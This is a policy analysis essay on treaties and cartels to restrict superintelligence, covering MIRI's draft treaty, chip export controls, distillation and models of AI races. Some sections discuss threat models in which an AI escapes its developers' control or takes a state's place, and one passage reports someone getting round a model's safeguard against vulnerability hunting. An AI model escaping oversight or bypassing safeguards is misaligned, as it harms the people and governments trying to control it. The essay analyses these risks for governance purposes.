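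These measures would work best against large projects. MIRI acknowledges that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could try a new approach to AI without attracting much attention. A ban on publishing would also face a legal challenge in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

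Inspection could also spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would review the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP. Any efficient methods they saw would be very useful to a government planning a breakout.

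### Two governments in charge

The draft binds all its parties alike but gives them very unequal power. The governing council begins with two members, the United States and China, and may never have any others. It appoints the head of the technical body and decides policy by consensus, so each member has a veto. Other parties can suggest amendments, but only the council has to approve them. Under the NPT, an amendment needs the support of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

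*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, would have shared power more widely. Its limits on training are nearly the same, but its council would have fifteen members, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council joined by ten states elected by a conference of all parties. Most decisions would need only a majority. The agency would also keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas in the later draft the United States and China receive everything.

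MIRI favours the smaller council because the two countries lead in AI, no agreement can work without them, and neither is likely to accept the other's word or be outvoted on its own security. But the veto is a serious weakness, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus. The United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Xinjiang. Inspectors would still have continuous access to declared data centres, but each government would depend on its own spies to monitor undeclared sites, which is where nuclear safeguards failed.

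Washington and Beijing could also agree to loosen the limits for themselves. The technical body may authorise training above the ceiling for purposes that it considers safe, subject to the council's veto, and the council can amend the treaty. The voting rules would not prevent the two governments from building superintelligence jointly while everyone else stayed under the ceiling. The other parties would have joined a universal ban, but the ceiling would then constrain only them. Giving them a vote on any increase in the ceiling would close this gap without threatening either government's veto.

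### Protective actions

Article XII lets parties act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. Parties should start with trade sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, a party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. That party must publish its reasons, limit the damage to what is necessary and stop once the threat has gone. Other parties agree in advance not to retaliate.

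The NPT has no clause authorising force, though states have used force against nuclear programmes anyway. MIRI cites the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. It argues that writing the threat of force into a treaty makes the threat more credible and lets the treaty set limits on it. But the attacks also led to calls in Iran to leave the NPT, so using force may also push states to abandon a treaty.

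Force is also a much less believable threat against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and either might not accept a strike on one of its data centres as a lawful protective measure, even if it had signed a treaty that called it one. Article XII would probably deter them mainly through the fear that a detected violation would restart the race. It would constrain all other countries much more.

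### Adopting the treaty in stages

MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once, and says the political will does not yet exist. In one possible route it sketches, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and start tracking the chips on their own territory. Next they would open secure lines of communication and give notice of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test inspection methods together, before turning the results into a treaty that other countries could join. Permission to keep large chip clusters would be one inducement to join.

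Arms control has often developed this way, but the longer preparation takes, the stricter the limits would have to be, because efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Over three years, that compute would fall 27-fold at MIRI's own rate. The ceiling would then have to start at about 4 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁴, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would be less than a single H100. The draft therefore makes most sense if it is prepared in advance and adopted quickly, perhaps after an accident. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour some preparation of this kind. They want the United States to speed up work on verification so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

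### Lost benefits

The most obvious objection to the draft is that people would lose some of the benefits of AI. MIRI replies that existing models could keep running and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars and drug discovery. This answers the fear that a treaty would take away today's AI. The reply is less convincing about future benefits, because the halt could last for decades and a better general model might speed up research in every field at once.

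MIRI's stronger argument is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to justify the treaty, and that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. For anyone who accepts that estimate, a delay of a few decades is reasonable. Fist and colleagues are less certain of the danger, and want any intervention to target only the riskiest development and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. The two sides disagree mainly because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is, and the design of the treaty cannot settle that.

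### Surveillance

The draft would give governments new powers to track chips, monitor data centres and question researchers. An authoritarian government could misuse all of these powers, and a democratic one might be tempted to do so. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. It adds that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research.

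Almost any amount of surveillance looks acceptable compared with a superintelligent dictatorship, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much the treaty needs. The better defence is that the chip rules apply to large clusters, which few individuals own. The research rules are more worrying because they would let officials monitor where thousands of people work and what they publish, and the technical body could move the boundary of forbidden research whenever it thought this necessary.

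### Progress without training

A model can also become more useful without further training if its users give it more time to work on a problem or run many copies together. The draft's definition of training excludes these methods because they don't change the model's parameters. By 2025 they were already an important source of progress. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The draft's ceilings would limit the later stages of training, but not how long the finished models could think.

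MIRI replied that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer simply by running. It proposed halting training before anyone built a model that could, and warned that monitoring would have to become more invasive if governments waited. Governments have waited, and Fist and colleagues note that AI is now better than people at many parts of software development. If existing models can do much of the research needed to build their successors, that research would continue inside permitted data centres despite a ban on large training runs. Inspectors would have to check what people were asking the models to do, and MIRI concedes that it does not know how difficult that would be.

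## How could a few states block competitors while continuing their own programmes?

The leading states could escape most of the inspections in MIRI's draft by forming a cartel that restricted only other countries. No treaty sets up such a cartel, but the United States already imposes some restrictions of this kind on China and dozens of other countries, mostly on its own authority. Its experience is the best evidence of how well a cartel's methods would work.

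### NPT+

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a regime of this kind, called "NPT+". A small club of major powers stops the technology from spreading beyond its members. The members agree on norms for using it and compensate the countries they exclude, for example by letting them use AI models over the internet without handing over the models.

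NPT+ sets no vertical limit on the club's members. The United States and China may own any number of chips and train models of any size. The norms might require members to do little more than explain their military doctrines to each other, which a government can do without revealing how its systems work.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors think a club would be much easier to set up than limits on everyone. Tracking goods as they cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting a rival's data centres, and exporters can cut off a country without its consent. They also argue that cheating matters less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. But nobody has superintelligence yet, so an outsider that cheated might become the first to get it.

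They also expect the club to weaken. Excluded countries will resent the cost, and the members' own companies will want to sell to them. During the Cold War, Western governments controlled sensitive exports through a strict committee called CoCom. Once the Soviet threat had gone, they replaced it with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states exchange information and police arms transfers. Members may also ignore violations by friendly states. The three authors also say that NPT+ would not be enough if the temptation to take dangerous risks stayed high as AI improved.

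### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a non-proliferation plan that would deny AI to a much smaller group, "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They would leave the United States and China free to train models of any size, but expect the threat of sabotage to deter either from trying to dominate the other.

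The plan depends on knowing where every advanced chip is. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and the owner would have to report any resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check. A chip can also estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals between it and several known landmarks, and it could switch itself off in the wrong country. Manufacturers could also make chips that need a regular digital permit, or that connect only to approved chips, so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to eliminate them.

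They hope China would copy these controls out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. This is a good precedent for cooperation against terrorists, but a weaker one for cooperation against, say, India or France, which the United States or China might prefer to have as a customer.

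### Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel"

In a chapter for RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use "cartel" differently, to mean a group of leading states and companies that agree on standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They suggest distinct hardware, watermarks, and a requirement that military systems reach decisions in a way people can follow and audit. Members would impose stricter conditions on outsiders than on themselves. A country that wanted a member to protect it or supply it with military AI would have to adopt the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes its customers accept inspections.

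They think companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI, and being shut out of a regulated market is expensive. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

This cartel would not restrict civilian superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say their scheme could work only if the first state to build human-level AI gained no massive advantage that would let it eliminate its adversaries, an assumption that many supporters of a superintelligence treaty reject. If the first state did gain such an advantage, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement.

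| Proposal | Whom it restricts | What the leading states may still do |
|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Countries outside a club of major powers | Train models of any size, within norms on their use |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorists and small pariah states | Train models of any size, at the risk of sabotage by a rival |
| Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" | Countries that will not mark their military AI | Develop civilian AI without limit, and military AI that meets the standards |

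### Export controls on chips

The United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, when it stopped China from buying the best ones, such as Nvidia's A100. A year later the government extended the ban to more chips, and Nvidia designed weaker ones, including the H20, to stay within the limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and then announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds (Becher, 2025).

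The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to copying the NPT's two classes of state. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, and controlled the export of some models. But American companies and allies protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Emery-Xu and his co-authors had predicted this kind of pressure from a club's own companies, but they expected it to build up over time, whereas here it helped to defeat the rule before it took effect.

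The United States loosened its chip controls on China further in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off limits. In January 2026, officials began to consider each licence application for chips like the H200 on its merits, instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The seller has to certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough chips and that the customer has adequate security, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The government's share of the revenue also gives it a financial interest in approving sales. The Information's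 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government was itself limiting imports, reportedly to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it approved the first deliveries, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

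That is a very large allowance. By American measures an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, and on MIRI's figures 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year used less compute than that. One company's licence could also supply as many chips as MIRI's lower estimate of the total number of H100s smuggled into China.

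Controls on chip-making machines work more slowly but could matter more, because a country that has the machines no longer needs to import chips. The United States has used its influence to keep the Dutch firm ASML's most advanced machines out of China. China still makes AI chips, and James says they have cornered the domestic market. China's government has been steering buyers towards these chips, so their market share doesn't show that they match Nvidia's. But the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a large protected market in which to improve.

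### Renting chips abroad

A company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country over the internet. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), the Singapore-based company Megaspeed supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

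In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule meant to bring remote access to advanced chips into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). About 40 countries already needed licences to receive the chips (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). The rule extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

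The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule should prevent frontier-scale training at any one site. But they would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that operate as a single network, but a Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected sites.

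Chip designers also face a kind of tier system. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries can qualify for easier treatment, but Israeli designers cannot unless they already have individual approval. This resembles a supply-chain bloc, but Washington alone chose the members and can change the list at will. It is too early to say how well the rule works, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence.

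### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also remove its safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export some model weights, but the November rule removed that control along with the rest.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI companies can protect model weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated employees by restricting access and vetting staff more carefully. They consider it implausible that companies could protect the weights from the best intelligence agencies. Doing so could take years and would drive away many of the people who build the models. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals.

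If they are right, a cartel has a strong reason to include China. A cartel of the United States and its allies would have to protect its models from Chinese spies and would probably fail. If China were a member, the cartel would mainly have to resist less capable spies, though the United States and China would presumably keep stealing from each other.

Publishing a model's weights damages a cartel more than theft does, because everyone gets the model at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an international agreement not to publish any model with the skills of an expert virologist. A cartel would need a much wider ban, which would restrict Chinese companies most, since they publish the best open-weight models.

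### Cutting off foreign users

In June 2026 the US government also tried to restrict access to models over the internet, which is how most people use the strongest ones, without ever having the weights. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to every country and every foreign national. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of them, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government also believed that somebody had found a way round a safeguard against using Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

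Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted those employees and certain "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted all the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

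The episode showed that a government can cut off the whole world's access to a frontier model in a day. It also showed that this power is still crude, since users in Britain and Japan lost access along with those in China, and a rule against spreading the technology disrupted the developer's own research. A cartel that offered outsiders supervised access would need a reliable way to tell users apart. It would also need clearer law, because American export rules had not previously treated remote use of a model as an export.

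### Distillation

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need to steal the stronger model's weights, and it needs far less research than the original developer did. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The accusation does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation rather than their developers' own work.

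Distillation is a particular problem for NPT+, because the online access that compensates excluded countries also gives them material to train on. AI companies can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, but a determined developer can use intermediaries. The November chip rule covers some of these intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter may need a licence to supply a data centre if the exporter has reason to know that one of the centre's customers, Chinese or not, is training or providing AI models for a Chinese company.

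A developer that relies on distillation can approach the leading models but is unlikely to overtake them, so it could greatly shorten a cartel's lead without ending it.

### Sanctions

Export rules need penalties. The usual American penalty is to put a company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. The November rule also threatens to punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures including import restrictions. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Perhaps Malaysia was trying to avoid American penalties, though enforcing the disclosure rule would be much harder than announcing it.

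Sanctions are much less effective against China, which can retaliate, makes its own chips and is a customer Washington wants to keep. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) still favour denying AI technology to America's adversaries without asking for their cooperation. They argue that China would join an agreement only if it expected to gain an advantage from it.

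They may be right about China's motives, but acting alone makes a cartel harder to form. American policy currently treats China, the state a cartel would most need, as the main one to exclude. In Coe and Vaynman's model of the NPT, each superpower has to hold back its own clients. China has no reason to do that while it is the target of American controls, and it can win friends by offering models and chips to countries that the United States refuses.

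### How long does denial last?

Four years of chip controls have not given the United States a long lead. In 2024 Emery-Xu and his co-authors wrote that rivals could usually reproduce an advance in AI within months, and in 2025 Vaynman and Volpe expected China to reach rough parity despite the controls. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest American ones.

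Nobody knows how large that gap would have been without the controls, so its size doesn't directly measure their effect. Chinese firms have gone to some trouble to rent restricted chips abroad, so the controls probably hold them back. American companies also keep some models private for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so their lead may be longer than it looks.

The efficiency gains that would weaken MIRI's ceiling on training would also weaken a ban on chips. If these gains cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a follower limited to 1/*k* of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model after log *k* / log *g* years.

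| Follower's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it improves sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 8 months | 5 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

If a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, what matters is when the follower reaches it, even if the follower never catches up with the leader, which keeps improving in the meantime. The computing power needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year as methods improve. A cartel that limited an outsider to 1 per cent of the leader's computing power would therefore delay the outsider by only about four years, provided the outsider learned of better methods as soon as everyone else. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this, which is one reason nuclear export controls have lasted so much longer.

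### A two-member cartel with a one-year lead

Suppose that the United States and China overcame their rivalry and signed a treaty while their best models were a year ahead of everyone else's. It might have five rules:

- Neither member sells advanced chips or chip-making machines to other countries, except for data centres that a member supervises.
- Neither lets its companies publish or transfer the weights of new models.
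- People in other countries may use the members' models online after an identity check.
- Other countries promise not to train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and both members impose sanctions on any that do.
- Each member may train whatever it likes.

A rich country outside the cartel might have good engineers and a data centre of 10,000 H100s that it bought before the treaty. On MIRI's figures, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 120 days. Suppose the members' best models took that much compute, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. The outsider's methods are a year out of date, so it would need three times as much compute to match those models. That would take 360 days, about as long as the cartel's one-year lead.

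The cartel first fails when the members' newer methods reach the outsider. A few well-informed researchers who left American or Chinese companies for jobs at home might bring enough knowledge to cut the run from 360 days to about 120. Moving home would not break any of the five rules. The outsider already has the chips, so the ban on selling them would make no difference. Nobody would need to steal weights.

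The outsider would break its promise when the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, on the twelfth day. The members would have a good chance of spotting a cluster that large, but they would then have less than four months to agree on a response and make it work. Other governments had more than three years between North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT and its first nuclear test, and they did not prevent the test. If the outsider were an ally of one member, that member might prefer to set aside its objections, as the Carter administration did with Pakistan's bomb programme.

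The treaty could add a sixth rule to keep new methods secret. Members would then have to control what their researchers published and where those researchers went to work next. That would bring back some of the most intrusive parts of MIRI's draft and apply them to the American and Chinese companies that the cartel was supposed to leave alone.

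## Would fewer developers mean less danger?

A cartel with no vertical limit would make it harder for terrorists to get hold of a superintelligence. It would do much less about misalignment, because one failed programme is enough for disaster. It could also help a few governments, or a few people inside them, to dominate everyone else.

### Misuse by small groups

The strongest case for limiting superintelligence to a few developers concerns weapons of mass destruction. In RAND's collection on the AI race, the political scientist James Fearon argued that the main physical danger from advanced AI is that it would let individuals and small groups make such weapons. He mostly meant biological and chemical weapons, though he thought AI might also help with radiological or even nuclear ones. He wrote that if people everywhere could design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more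 than one of the world's 8 billion would try.

Fearon worries slightly less about governments. A government that releases a disease may infect its own people, and its enemies can retaliate. On this argument, whether the public has a dangerous model matters more than whether two governments or five have it. The most useful part of a cartel would then be its ban on publishing model weights.

The United States and China might agree to restrict access, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Fearon expects this to be harder than it was then, because scientists would benefit greatly from wide access to the same tools and forbidden work would be difficult to detect. Restrictions would also become less effective as the computing power needed for a given capability fell. Still, a delay of a few years would help if governments used it to prepare vaccines.

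Fearon wrote that he had no considered view on AI systems that act on their own account, so his argument does not cover misalignment.

### One failure is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if one state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger too. Each extra programme is another chance for that to happen. Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference a cartel might make.

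Suppose each programme has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of each new generation of models, any such loss is a catastrophe, and the programmes fail independently. With *n* programmes and *k* generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9ⁿᵏ. For one generation, that is about 65 per cent with ten programmes and 19 per cent with two. But if the two programmes build three generations, the risk rises to 47 per cent, and after five it reaches the same 65 per cent. A cartel without a vertical limit would therefore postpone much of the danger instead of removing it.

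The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Ten programmes, one generation | Two programmes, one generation | Two programmes, three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk each time, independent | 65% | 19% | 47% |
| Competition doubles the risk to 20% | 89% | 36% | 74% |
| Half of the 10% comes from a flaw that all programmes share | 45% | 15% | 38% |
| All programmes fail together or not at all | 10% | 10% | 27% |
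| Risk doubles with each generation | 65% | 19% | 81% |
| Risk halves with each generation | 65% | 19% | 31% |

Suppose each model from ten careful programmes carries a 10 per cent risk. If competition between the two remaining programmes doubles that to 20 per cent, three generations of their models are more dangerous than one generation from the ten. At 41 per cent per model, the two programmes would be as dangerous as the ten in a single generation.

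The assumption that the risks are independent is doubtful because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If they all rely on the same flawed safety technique, closing eight of the ten programmes achieves little. On the other hand, a small accident at one company might warn the others in time. The assumption that the risk is constant is also doubtful, because more capable models may be harder to control, while safety research may make each generation safer, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

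The comparison of ten with two also makes the cartel look better than it is, because a cartel would limit the number of states, not programmes. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all American, and several more companies compete in China. A cartel of the two countries would mostly exclude programmes that are behind the frontier, and the leading ones would keep racing.

### How competition affects safety

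*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

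Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it wins one time in *n* anyway, so the cut also adds *ε*/*n* to its expected losses from disaster. The teams settle where the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then

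1 − *μ* / (*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

With *μ* = 1 and the greatest enmity, the formula gives a risk of 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero, 60 and 80 per cent. Two teams with the greatest enmity are therefore nearly as dangerous as five with half as much, and a cartel whose members remained enemies would lose much of the benefit of being small.

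More information can also make the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk with two bitter rivals rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Having fewer teams can increase the risk too. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

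Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, so in their model nothing that later teams build can cause a disaster. They also assume that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, even a developer with no rivals could fail.

In a more recent model, the danger can build up over time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered companies racing from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing sooner improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, so each bears only part of the danger that its own haste creates.

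| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common speed limit, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common speed limit, with no cap on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

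In these calculations an extra company adds no danger of its own, so the whole difference in risk between two companies and five comes from the companies racing harder. Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and limiting their speed lowers it by 69. If the model is roughly right, this strongly supports a vertical limit.

Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, a common speed limit still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. The benefit of going slowly also depends on the assumption that safety research steadily makes later models less dangerous. If developers learned nothing from that research, delay would only prolong their exposure to models they could not control. Gan modelled companies, and two hostile governments might value winning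 more than companies do.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

A cartel would also change how far apart the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology in three stages. At any time, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second stage, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. At the third stage, a state can deploy the technology safely.

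Stafford and colleagues found that if the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning with what it has, the race is most dangerous when they are level. In either case, the state behind waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But if hostility is high and the state behind has a reasonable chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then hurry as well, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In this case the risk falls when the states draw level, because the state that was behind can get the same performance more safely.

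Cutting off a country's chips could therefore make it give up or make it reckless, depending on how far behind it falls. In a three-state version of the model, having two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement, but only when hostility and the laggard's chance of winning are both moderate. A cartel would create roughly this arrangement.

There is some evidence that people behave like the model's laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's last move. A government has advisers and far more to lose than a player in an experiment, so this is only weak evidence about states.

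The model leaves out some important possibilities. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a government facing conquest might not. Where the model allows several outcomes, they study the least dangerous one, so real rivals could do worse. They also fix the pace of research, so neither state can slow it down or speed it up.

### Concentration of power

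Keeping superintelligence from terrorists also keeps it from countries that might otherwise resist the cartel. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. They also warn that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a decisive lead could allow one state to rule the others, ending the present system in which none does. If that state lost control of its AI, the AI might take its place.

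Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let one state conquer another that has a well-protected nuclear arsenal. The attacker would have to destroy every hidden missile and submarine at once, or stop every weapon from getting through, and could not test either plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys or find other ways to deliver a bomb. North Korea's small arsenal already protects it from countries with far larger economies.

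If he is right, an excluded nuclear power such as France or India would be fairly safe from invasion. Most excluded countries have no nuclear weapons, so a cartel might give some of them a new reason to want an arsenal. A nuclear arsenal also would not keep a country from depending on the cartel for its medicines, software and scientific research.

The danger also exists inside the cartel's member states. A president or general who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of people to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose work Fearon cites, warn that a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person. Fewer programmes would mean fewer places where this could happen, but also fewer rivals able to stop anyone who succeeded.

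It is hard to choose a safe number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A single joint American and Chinese programme would end the race between the two countries, but nobody outside it would have comparable power. Two separate programmes could check each other, though they would have a reason to race.

### The best case for a cartel

A cartel's supporters can accept most of this and still prefer a cartel to the likely alternative, in which more countries join the race every year. A cartel would at least limit the number of countries in the race while researchers worked on safety. If outsiders were far enough behind, the members could pause without losing their lead.

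Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests how long such a pause might last. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, but has less left to copy as it closes the gap.

A cartel could also keep a universal ban possible by making a later vertical limit easier to negotiate. Two governments can bargain more easily than twenty, and inspectors would have fewer chip factories and large data centres to watch. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated so that governments could still restrain AI if they later judged it necessary.

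### The best case against it

The pause is useful only if the members take it, and each member's closest competitor would be another member of the cartel. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. China could be years ahead of Brazil and still have no time to spare for safety if it were only weeks ahead of the United States.

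Even successful safety research might not help as much as it should, because the members could use it to go faster. Gan calculates that making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if three companies kept to the same speed, but only to 66 per cent once they sped up in response. Stafford and colleagues found cases in which a safety improvement increases the total risk, because it leads states to deploy a powerful version they would otherwise have avoided.

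A protected lead also weakens the leaders' reasons to stop. If many countries were about to build superintelligence, the United States and China might prefer a universal ban to a world in which anybody could cause a disaster. A cartel would ease that worry while their companies kept profiting from the race.

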